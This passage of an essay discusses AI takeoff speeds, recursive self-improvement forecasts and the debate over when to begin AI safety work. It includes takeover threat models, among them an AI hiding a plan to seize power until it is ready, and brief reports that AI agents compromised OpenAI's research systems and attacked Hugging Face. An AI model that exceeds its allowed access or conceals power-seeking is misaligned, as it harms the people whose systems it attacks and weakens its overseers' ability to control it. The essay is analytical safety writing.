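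A single rating can mislead even within one game, such as Go. In 1998, the year after Handtalk's success against the trainees, an amateur ranked only 5-kyu gave the program a 17-stone handicap and beat it. According to computer-go.info, he had played many games to find its weaknesses.

Uneven ability makes "wait until AI reaches human level" a risky rule. Suppose AI's skill at research is 100 points ahead of its common sense on the slow scale, and both gain two points a year. When its common sense reaches the average human's, its research skill is already at Einstein's level. People who waited for all-round human ability would have missed the fifty years in which AI's research skill rose from the average human's level to Einstein's. If AI could not cause a catastrophe without common sense, waiting might do little harm. The time left therefore depends on which abilities make AI dangerous as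 well as on how fast AI improves.

### Whether a slower takeoff brings earlier effects

AI's effects on the world may lag behind its abilities, as in Cowen's argument about slow adoption. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff". Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, since weaker systems would already be transforming the world before anyone built a superintelligence. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect more time to pass before AI has large effects.

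They were holding different dates fixed. If superintelligence arrives in 2050 either way, AI might start to transform the economy in 2042 under a slow takeoff and in 2049 under a fast one, so the slow takeoff has the earlier impact. But the date of superintelligence depends on how AI progresses. A fast takeoff might produce superintelligence in 2035 with little warning, while a slow one might start to change the economy in 2034 and produce superintelligence only in 2050, so the largest effects would come fifteen years later. Christiano compares how long people have between the first great changes and superintelligence, which is what matters to somebody who plans to wait for those changes.

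If Christiano is right, people will have time to learn from weaker systems. Alexander concluded that people who expect a slow takeoff should worry less about getting every technical detail right in advance and work more on being able to steer governments and companies. This is a reason to put off some technical work, but not all preparation, because Christiano expected the process to last only a few years and thought people could easily fail if they had not prepared.

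Yudkowsky doubted that weaker AI would change the economy much, because regulation and slow adoption would hold it back. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval and production take up the rest of the time. He expected economic growth of about 5% a year to continue until AI killed everyone. On that view, researchers who wait for AI to transform the economy before starting the technical work will never start it. They have to finish it before the dangerous system exists, without being able to test it on anything similar.

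## What makes a takeoff fast or slow, and the evidence so far

Alexander's slow and moderate scenarios both have AI gaining two points a year throughout. The rate would rise if AI systems took over the research that produces better AI systems, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. It works as a loop:

1. An AI system does work that human AI researchers used to do, such as writing code, running experiments or devising training methods.
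2. The work produces a more capable system, or an equally capable one that needs fewer computer chips.
3. The company runs the new system on the chips it already has and gets more research out of them each month.
4. The next improvement arrives sooner, unless it is harder to find than the last one was.

The *Superintelligence FAQ* gives an example in which an AI starts on 1 January making forty breakthroughs a year, or about one every nine days, and each breakthrough makes it 10% faster. By Alexander's calculation, it makes one breakthrough a day by 20 March and one per second by late on 29 March.

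The waits between breakthroughs form a geometric series, because each is 1/1.1 times as long as the one before. The first wait is 365 ÷ 40 = 9.125 days, so the total is:

9.125 × (1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + …) = 9.125 × 11 ≈ 100 days

Infinitely many waits therefore fit into 100 days, and the process runs away on about 11 April. Alexander's dates for the first three breakthroughs are right, but his later ones are too early. After any breakthrough, the next wait is one eleventh of the time left before the runaway. So the AI reaches one breakthrough a day on about 31 March, with eleven days left, and one a second only in the last eleven seconds. By then it has made about 140 breakthroughs and works nearly 800,000 times as fast as it did in January.

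No real process speeds up without limit, and Alexander wrote that the cycle would stop at some physical barrier. Even if each breakthrough made the AI only 1% faster, the waits would add up to 101 times the first one, and the runaway would come after two and a half years. The size of each gain matters much less to the example than the assumption that every breakthrough takes the same amount of work. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so later ones may take more work.

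| Extra work each breakthrough needs, compared with the last | Length of each wait, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | Runs away after 100 days |
| 5% | 0.95 | Runs away after 201 days |
| 10% | 1.00 | One breakthrough every nine days, indefinitely |
| 15% | 1.05 | 23 breakthroughs in the first year, 11 in the second |

If each breakthrough makes the AI 10% faster, progress runs away within seven months when each one takes 5% more work than the last, but slows down when each takes 15% more. Progress can also be fast without accelerating. When each breakthrough takes 10% more work, the AI keeps making forty a year indefinitely, and those forty gains of 10% make it about 45 times faster by the end of the first year.

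### When the loop accelerates

Researchers summarise the balance between faster research and harder problems in a single number, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date on AI software doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do. Doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient if r is 2, and about 40% more efficient if r is 0.5.

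Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles how much research the chips can do each month. If r is above 1, this more than makes up for the problems getting harder, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and growth slows. With a fixed number of chips, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In Alexander's example, 5% extra work per breakthrough corresponds to an r of about 2, and 15% to about 0.7.

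Suppose that the first doubling after AI takes over the research lasts four months. The time needed for ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, then depends on r:

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 25 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 8 years |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 341 years |

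The four months are an arbitrary choice, and a thousandfold gain in efficiency might not amount to superintelligence. Still, the table shows that a modest change in r can stretch a takeoff from two years to eight, and that a larger change can make it as slow as any Bostrom described.

One way to estimate r is to compare how quickly software efficiency has improved with how quickly the effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson (2025) used this kind of evidence in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* and concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Researchers at Forethought later estimated that r would be about 1.2 when AI first automates all of the research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. On the table's assumptions, a thousandfold gain would take thousands of years if r were 0.4 and ten months if it were 3.6. The researchers estimated about a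 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, thinks the loop depends mainly on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates what would happen if AI's research taste improved while its coding ability and supply of chips stayed the same. With the median settings, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, which corresponds roughly to an r of 0.8. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster. In the group's earlier model, built for the scenario *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, equivalent to an r of about 2. Most of the change came from a lower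 estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

The two groups' central estimates therefore fall on opposite sides of 1, too close to tell from the evidence which is right. Kokotajlo called the process "a very poorly understood phenomenon" and said he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines. He expected that over the following year, arguments about how to model takeoff would matter more than new data.

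### Chips, experiments and training time

AI research requires experiments as well as thought, and experiments need chips. The simple version of the loop leaves this out. If a company doubles the number of AI researchers it runs without getting more chips for experiments, each researcher can run only half as many experiments. In the AI Futures Model, better coding therefore helps less and less as computing power for experiments becomes the main constraint.

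The general principle, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose coding takes 80% of the time in a research project and AI makes it eight times faster. The project becomes only 3.3 times faster, and even instant coding would make it only five times faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's AI model, Claude, was producing so much code that human review had become a new bottleneck.

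Training takes time as well. Eth and Davidson point out that training an AI system from scratch takes months, however quickly researchers think of improvements. A minimum delay of this kind would prevent the April runaway in Alexander's example. If no breakthrough could take effect in less than a week, the AI would make 51 breakthroughs in the first year and end the year about 130 times faster than it began. Growth would be steady rather than explosive, though it could still be very fast.

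Eth and Davidson think there may be ways around both limits. For example, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project suggests that a company with an enormous supply of AI researchers could move them to problems that need more thought and fewer experiments. But when the AI Futures Project added training runs to its model in 2026, very fast takeoffs became less likely. One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also allowed for serial bottlenecks the model might have missed. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months between AI that automates coding and AI that matches top experts at almost everything.

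More chips would relax these limits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe two feedback loops that are slower than the software loop. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, it helps build the factories and machines that make them. Cotra's slower view of takeoff is based on the second kind of feedback. These loops start later because factories take longer to build than software takes to write, but they could keep progress going after the software loop fades.

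Even if present trends don't accelerate, AI research effort would grow far beyond that of human researchers. Forethought estimates that the cost of running an AI of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5 times. Together these would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. If AI matched the total effort of human researchers in one year, it would be doing 625 times as much two years later. Forethought thinks this would bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The trends behind this estimate will not continue indefinitely, however. Forethought expects the largest training runs to meet limits on electricity and other inputs after growing roughly another 10,000-fold, probably well within ten years.

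### How long the models expect takeoff to last

The AI Futures Project starts its clock at the "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. It stops the clock at superintelligence, which it defines by a gap. At almost every intellectual task, the AI must be as far above the best humans as twice the distance between the best humans and the median professional. In December 2025 Lifland estimated the time between the two:

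| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model's result | Lifland's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than three years | 43% | 60% |

He raised the model's figures mainly because it left out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. He gives a 40% chance of more than three years. These figures start from an automated coder, which would still be below human level at many other tasks, so the time from human-level AI to superintelligence would be shorter.

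METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reached broadly similar results with eight adjustable numbers instead of 33. Its assumptions were deliberately conservative. In the median simulation, AI did more than 99% of AI research by late 2032, and in most simulations research output was 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The note also criticised the AI Futures Model for depending too much on one assumption about whether AI's progress on long tasks is speeding up by itself. Changing that assumption could move the model's forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

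METR's model is a simplified version of the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. The AI Futures Project has also said that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out anything governments or companies might do to slow it down.

### The case for a transition over decades

The fullest case for a slow transition is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them, and argue that adoption sets the pace. One of their examples is electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings, production lines and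 jobs around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and organisations have to test a system carefully before relying on it.

They also doubt that a very intelligent AI could think its way past these limits, because some knowledge comes only from trying things in the real world. An AI that easily beats people at chess might have little advantage over trained people with good tools in forecasting political events or persuading others.

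Anthropic expects rapid progress but accepts part of this argument. It notes in its essay that more intelligence cannot reveal early what a drug does over decades or bring forward an election. Forethought likewise expects progress to speed up most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive.

The main reply is that recursive self-improvement needs only a few AI companies to automate their own work, not wide adoption, and these companies have adopted AI very quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median user among the company's researchers made only modest use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run code by themselves) at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median user was using more than $600 of computing a day at the company's public prices.

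Software development outside the AI companies has also changed quickly. Programmers submitted code to GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, roughly one billion times in 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic reported, they were doing so 275 million times a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. But software is unusually easy to change, so this growth is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals or power stations will adopt AI.

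*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a policy essay, predicts that AI research will be automated almost entirely behind closed doors, and probably not in one recognisable event. It also says that automation might only speed up progress with the present kind of AI, and that this might matter less than many people in the industry believe.

The two sides have since narrowed their disagreement. In a joint article in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a system much closer to full human ability existed. They also agreed that such a system would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They still disagree mostly about whether such a system is close, and measurements of how well AI does AI research are directly relevant to that question.

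### How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. It has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. A later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure with its existing tasks.

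The effect on the speed of research is much harder to measure, and the available figures for coding and related work differ widely:

- Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.
- In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.
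- Kokotajlo's median estimate in mid-2026 was that AI made programmers at AI companies about twice as fast.
- A METR study found a gain of 4% to 20%. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

The first figure counts lines of code, the second relies on people's impressions, and none of them measures the speed of AI research as a whole. If coding takes half of the time spent on research and AI makes it twice as fast, research speeds up by only a third.

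The trend in coding speed may be more informative than its level. Kokotajlo assumes that the gain over the original speed doubles every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponds to working twenty times as fast. Going from twice as fast to twenty times as fast would then take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If the doubling time were ten months, it would take about three and a half years.

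OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a human researcher worked. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total human working time. Agents may waste some of those hours, and researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown greatly. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days, and that it aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

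In one case, an AI did a substantial part of the work of building another. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes a model's skills and behaviour. OpenAI said Sol's work had saved its researchers several weeks. But improving a smaller model is still some way from producing a successor better than itself.

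### Whether AI can choose what to research

AI does best when someone else has set the goal. For example, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These speedups depend heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so they don't imply that real training will become 52 times faster, but the improvement from one model to the next is large.

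Results are much worse when the AI has to decide what would count as progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked for a way to detect when a certain kind of model is given data that differ from its usual data. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 for using the model, separate funds for experiments and full access to the web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading AI conference.

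They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, which most of the twelve experts surveyed beforehand had not expected. The problem was the agents' judgement. They started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human researchers, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, unconvincing tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents' own automated reviews repeatedly rated the papers inadequate, but the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for running the model.

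Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures. The study still covered only two research questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own views on how to answer the questions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped run the study, had already argued publicly for a slow transition. However, the team published the reviews and other records so that other experts could check its conclusions.

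Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked agents without internet access to improve the training of a small language model. Some models chose and ran experiments much better than others, but none produced a fundamentally new method. Human researchers working on a well-known version of the same problem had earlier devised Muon, a training method that alone cut the training time by 21%.

These failures would matter less if AI progress depended mainly on small improvements. Anthropic argues that it does, because major new ideas arrive years apart and in between researchers mostly make systems larger, see what breaks and fix it. If AI does nearly all of that work, each human researcher can direct far more of it, and progress speeds up even if AI never develops good judgement. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research.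 The loop could therefore start before AI can write a good research paper, although people would still choose the research directions, which would limit its speed.

AI's judgement also seems to be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test favours AI because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

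Other tests suggest faster progress. According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste in preliminary results from P-Zero Research. Those tasks had answers the researchers could check, which makes them easier than the questions in the Kirgis study.

Forecasts of when AI will fully automate its own development differ accordingly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a more than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. Google DeepMind has set one threshold for AI that could automate AI research and another for AI that could greatly accelerate it, and reported that Gemini 4 Argon had reached neither. The forecasting company FutureSearch gave about a 31% chance that a threshold crossing would be reported by the end of 2027.

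Any acceleration may also be hard to see while it is happening. METR (2026) pointed out in July that researchers can measure faster progress in AI's abilities only after a model with those abilities exists. They then have to separate the contribution of AI systems doing research from those of human researchers and extra computing power.

### Which takeoff lengths remain plausible

AI of the present kind seems unlikely to start a takeoff that lasts only days or weeks. Training a new system takes months, experiments compete for a limited supply of chips, and current agents often fail to recognise which research is worth doing. Their judgement may improve before the other two constraints ease. An AI with good judgement might also find a method that needs far less training or far fewer experiments, so a very short takeoff remains possible. Nobody has observed AI doing all of its own research,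 and failures before that point are weak evidence about how fast progress would be after it.

The view that takeoff will last many decades has also become harder to defend. Takeoff could be quick even if most of the economy adopts AI slowly, because AI research is among the first activities AI companies are automating. A takeoff lasting many decades would require a lasting obstacle within AI research, such as a long failure to improve AI's judgement, or an r well below 1 together with an end to the rapid growth in computing power. Anthropic thought a stall in progress unlikely because every ability it could measure was still improving. The company has a commercial interest in that view, and the trends it relies on cover only a few years.

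A takeoff could still take anywhere from several months to about a decade, and most current forecasts fall in that range. Most of these forecasts are moderate on Bostrom's scale, so they do not meet Alexander's condition for postponing AI safety work.

People could also lengthen a takeoff deliberately. In July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on a model called Astra, and the computing power its researchers used on models of that class fell by a further 59% in a week. But researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. A company that slows work on one model may therefore do little to slow its research as a whole, unless it also controls how the freed chips are used.

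## What is gained by waiting

People who start work on a distant danger can easily work on the wrong thing. Toby Ord called this nearsightedness in a 2014 post for the Oxford-based Global Priorities Project. He wrote that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done at the time would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

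Ord imagined someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the most serious risk, or that she had worked on an unimportant part of it. Regulation might have mattered more than technical research, or mainstream AI researchers might have solved her problem anyway. Later researchers might also have tools that let them do the same work much faster.

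Ord gave the figure of a tenth without calculating it, but a few ordinary doubts multiply to roughly that. Suppose a piece of research has a 50% chance of addressing the right risk, a 40% chance of taking a useful approach, and a 50% chance of finding something that nobody else would have found in time. Its expected value is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10% of what it would be if all three were certain. If later tools would halve the time the research takes, the figure falls to 5%.

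The loss depends on how far ahead people are looking. When Ord wrote, the median expert in a survey of 174 gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and leading researchers gave it the same chance by 2050, so most of the danger seemed to lie 25 to 35 years away. Research on systems that exist now or will within two years loses much less. Ord also applied the estimate only to research on specific dangers, since money, skills and influence stay useful whichever danger turns out to matter.

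### Robin Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that AI will eventually deserve a great deal of effort, but in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) he said it was probably too early for that. He thinks people should wait until most problems appear in a substantial form before working on them, and that anyone who wants to start earlier has to explain why this case is an exception.

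Robin Hanson's main reasons for waiting are that later workers will know more and have more to spend. He wrote in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. Ord estimated that ordinary investments would buy about twice as much labour after two or three decades. If each hour of that labour is also ten times as valuable because researchers can see the problem clearly, a donor who waits gets twenty times the value for the same money.

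Hanson also expects concrete signs of problems to appear before it is too late. Most failures are frequent and small. A car crash kills a few people at most, so engineers can study real crashes and improve the next car. When engineers have to prevent a failure that has never happened, as they sometimes do with a nuclear plant, they go through a detailed design and ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst or strut broke. Hanson doubts that anyone can do this for a machine when all they know about it is that it will be very intelligent.

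Hanson asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war or addiction to social media, to show how little early workers might achieve. In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) moved the date to 1500 and argued that people then could have done little to work out how to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. He concluded that people today should mostly save their resources or improve the control of organisations that already exist. He also thinks that training specialists to build a field is worthwhile only shortly before people need it.

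Early warnings may even do harm. Hanson said that enthusiasts have been announcing for fifty years that the time for space colonisation has come, and the public has learned to ignore them. If the right time does come, people may therefore wait too long. He worried that decades of premature alarm about robots would have the same effect.

Hanson still thought a few people should always be asking whether it was time to start work on AI safety. Ten might be enough, he thought, and a hundred probably would be. He suggested that it might be time to set up a system for tracking AI's progress, so that people would know when to begin. The number of researchers bothered him less than how much attention AI risk received from people who think seriously about the future, because this attention left so little for other possibilities.

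### The exception for a sudden takeoff

Hanson does not consider losing control of an AI system an emergency in itself. In his 2022 post he gave the example of a taxi firm whose scheduling AI stops sending cars to waiting passengers. The firm would soon notice and replace the AI. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army could do much more damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but people already live with the risk that managers or generals will turn on those they serve. The owners suffer most of the loss, liability insurance can compensate bystanders, and other firms and armies limit what any one firm or army can do.

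These protections would fail if a single AI system quickly became more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky called this "foom" when they debated it in the 2000s. No rival could contain such a system, and there might be no smaller disasters beforehand for people to learn from. People would have to do the safety work in advance, because they couldn't predict when the system would appear or influence it afterwards. Hanson accepted this reasoning but thought the scenario unlikely, so he doubted that large efforts to control AI were worthwhile yet.

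Its likelihood depends on what he calls lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. He told AI Impacts that if everything depended on one breakthrough, and the average wait was two centuries, the breakthrough would have a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year, which he thought high enough to justify doing something. If progress instead consisted of many small advances, the wait for human-level AI would be within about 10% of its expected length.

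A simple calculation gives the same result. Suppose that human-level AI requires several steps in sequence, that each takes a random length of time, and that together they take 200 years on average.

| Number of equal steps | Typical error in the expected date | Chance of arrival within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 39% |
| 10 | 63 years | 3% |
| 100 | 20 years | Less than one in a billion |

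If reaching human-level AI takes a hundred small steps, people could safely do nothing for a century, but only if they know that the steps take about 200 years in total on average. The steps might take thirty years, and people cannot tell which it will be from the smoothness of progress. Hanson relied on experienced researchers for his belief that AI was still far from human level.

He pointed to innovation in general as evidence that progress is not very lumpy. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, with no jump making up much of the total gain. In every academic field, the few most-cited papers receive only a small fraction of all citations. AlphaGo was a large jump, he said, but no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing. He expects big advances in narrow technologies to average out over a category as wide as "mental tasks". However, citations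 are an indirect measure, because they show how much other researchers used a paper, not how much more machines could do because of it.

Hanson's condition for waiting is easier to meet than Alexander's. In 2023 he predicted that sometime in the next few centuries, probably because of AI, the world economy would go through a transition of roughly a decade and then double every few months or faster. He thought a decade would give companies plenty of time to notice faulty AI systems through ordinary testing. So he would be willing to wait even if takeoff lasted only ten years, as long as many competing systems advanced together. Ten years would still be too short for the slowest kinds of safety work.

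### Replies that need no sudden takeoff

Hanson wrote in 2017 that foom still seemed to be the main reason for society to worry about AI at that point. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019) with four reasons that would apply even if many AI systems advanced together:

- AI systems that are far more capable than people may not respect their property rights.
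- Giving an AI the right values, and keeping them stable, is likely to make it more expensive to design and run. If companies deploy human-level AI without doing this, safer systems may never catch up.
- AI systems' share of the economy could grow slowly by their standards but quickly by human ones.
- Superintelligent systems could manipulate people's beliefs and values, and they might follow soon after human-level AI has made the difficulty obvious.

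AI's share of the economy could grow fast without any sudden jump. If AI systems controlled 1% of the world's wealth, and their holdings grew by 50% a year while everyone else's grew by 5%, they would control half of it in about 13 years.

Dai's reasons are a strong reply to the comparison with taxi firms and disloyal generals, because courts and insurers can contain a rogue only while they are more powerful than it is. They are less helpful in deciding when to begin safety work. Hanson, who had heard a similar argument from Paul Christiano, told AI Impacts that worse consequences would justify more effort but not necessarily earlier effort. The argument about cost does concern timing, since a safe design finished five years after unsafe systems have spread may come too late to replace them.

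In the discussion below the post, Hanson argued that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, not on how long they spend. Dai answered that the scarce resource was talent, which can't be saved for later. A researcher who does something else today does not give the field an extra researcher in twenty years. Money can be saved, but the pool it joins will probably be large by then, and qualified people to spend it on may still be hard to find. If Dai is right, the donor's twentyfold gain from waiting mostly disappears.

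The two also disagreed about dates. Dai suggested that the world might already have passed the point at which substantial work was worthwhile, but admitted that he knew of no really good argument that AGI would arrive within a few decades. Hanson wrote that it "isn't remotely close". Dai had quoted Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these predictions crazy and extreme, and said he would happily bet against them.

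In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), the entrepreneur Liron Shapira attacked the historical comparisons. He agreed that people in 1500 could not have planned how to control modern organisations, and that controlling AI is also complicated. But he argued that nobody in 1500 was within a decade or two of building something far more intelligent than any team of people, which would probably kill everyone if they had not learned to control it. The comparison with 1500 therefore assumes that AI is centuries away, whereas someone in 1890 had a much better chance of doing something useful about the twentieth century.

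Shapira also asked when it is legitimate to extend an economic trend. To predict whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction, people would study the effects of the explosion and would not object that economic transitions have always taken longer than a few minutes. Hanson's trend includes very few earlier transitions, such as those to farming and to industry, so it is weak evidence of how long the next one will last. Hanson complained that Shapira offered no other basis for estimating the speed, only the fact that nobody could rule out a fast transition.

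Hanson's best point was that Shapira could not use the AI's superintelligence to explain why its owners had failed to notice the danger earlier, when it was still weak. Another participant explained the failure differently, saying that AI companies had no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing that would automatically stop a training run when a model became too capable. Hanson thought businesses would notice because customers would leave and businesses track their revenue closely. Lost revenue may expose a scheduler that forgets passengers, but an AI that was planning to seize power would have every reason to keep customers happy until it was ready.

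### What capable AI systems have changed

Hanson's premise that AI was far away has aged the worst. In 2019 he put human-level AI at least a century off. He said almost all experienced researchers agreed that it was not close, and that he would be very surprised to hear one say otherwise. Since then, as Clark reported, chief scientists and co-founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to control its pace. The companies may be wrong about how close they are, but Hanson can no longer appeal to a consensus of experts.

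He can also no longer say there is nothing concrete to study, because researchers can now examine, test and retrain the systems they worry about. In 2022 he observed that no AI system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in 2026 was nothing like a coup, but it was the kind of visible failure he said people should wait for. By his own standard, work on such failures is no longer premature. He had already told AI Impacts in 2019 that it was a fine time to work on deepfakes and on defences against hackers, because people already faced those problems. The attack also supports his expectation that AI's problems would first appear on a survivable scale.

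Hanson's other premises have held up better. Several companies still compete at the frontier, and none has gained the overwhelming lead he thought very unlikely. AI may also change the economy slowly. In *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and Our Economic Future"), Jones (2026) compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, because total output is limited by the slow tasks people still do. Jones, a Stanford economist who has since gone on leave to work for Anthropic, thinks this could delay much faster growth for decades. He still recommends spending money to reduce the risk of catastrophe, so he does not treat slow growth as a reason to wait.

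There is also evidence that AI remains much better at tidy problems than at ordinary work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* explains that models still struggle with complicated real-world tasks. Some of the best tests put AI managers in charge of a real café and a real shop, where they must deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander still leaves some probability for AGI after 2045, partly out of respect for those who expect AI to develop like earlier technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan still expects AI to develop this way unless something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the trend.

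Hanson looked for such a break in job statistics. He had studied ratings of how automated about 800 kinds of American jobs were, and found that the factors predicting automation had changed little in twenty years. These statistics are a sensible way to track AI's effect on the whole economy, but they could miss a takeoff that began with the automation of research at a few AI companies, which employ a tiny share of the workforce.

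The case for waiting is therefore much narrower than it was in 2019. It is now weak for work on the faults of present systems or on the systems companies expect to build from them in the next few years. It is still strong for detailed plans to control a superintelligence whose design nobody knows, because researchers may still be working on the wrong problem.

### How much more work people would do later

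Cotton-Barratt and Ord give rough estimates for their claim that a slow takeoff would bring more and better safety work. Each researcher's work might become several times as valuable. If public support matched or exceeded support for action on climate change, people might do "perhaps hundreds of times" as much work as they had done in total until then.

If people did 200 times as much work after takeoff began as before it, the earlier work would make up about 0.5% of the total. If the later work were also three times as valuable per unit, the earlier work would contribute less than 0.2% of the value. This is the strongest quantitative argument for waiting under a slow takeoff, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded from it that safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast takeoff.

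They offered the figure as a guess about public concern. Reaching it could also take longer than a slow takeoff, since they counted any takeoff that took years as slow. If the total amount of safety work ever done doubled every year, it would take nearly eight years to grow 200-fold, or more than fifteen if it doubled every two years. A three-year takeoff could bring better-informed work, but it would probably end long before the field grew that large.

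### Whether richer societies buy more safety

People might also do more about catastrophic risks simply because they were richer. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, modelled a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety as technology improves. Technology, written A, sets the most that people could consume, and x is the share of this that they do consume. The risk per year of a catastrophe that ends civilisation is:

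risk = k × A^α × x^β

Here k is a constant, α measures how strongly better technology raises the risk, and β measures how strongly the risk responds to the share consumed. In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people still consume everything they can, the risk doubles. If they keep their consumption at its old level, so that x is one half, the risk falls by half. They could also hold the risk steady by consuming about 71% of what is possible, which is still 41% more than they consumed before.

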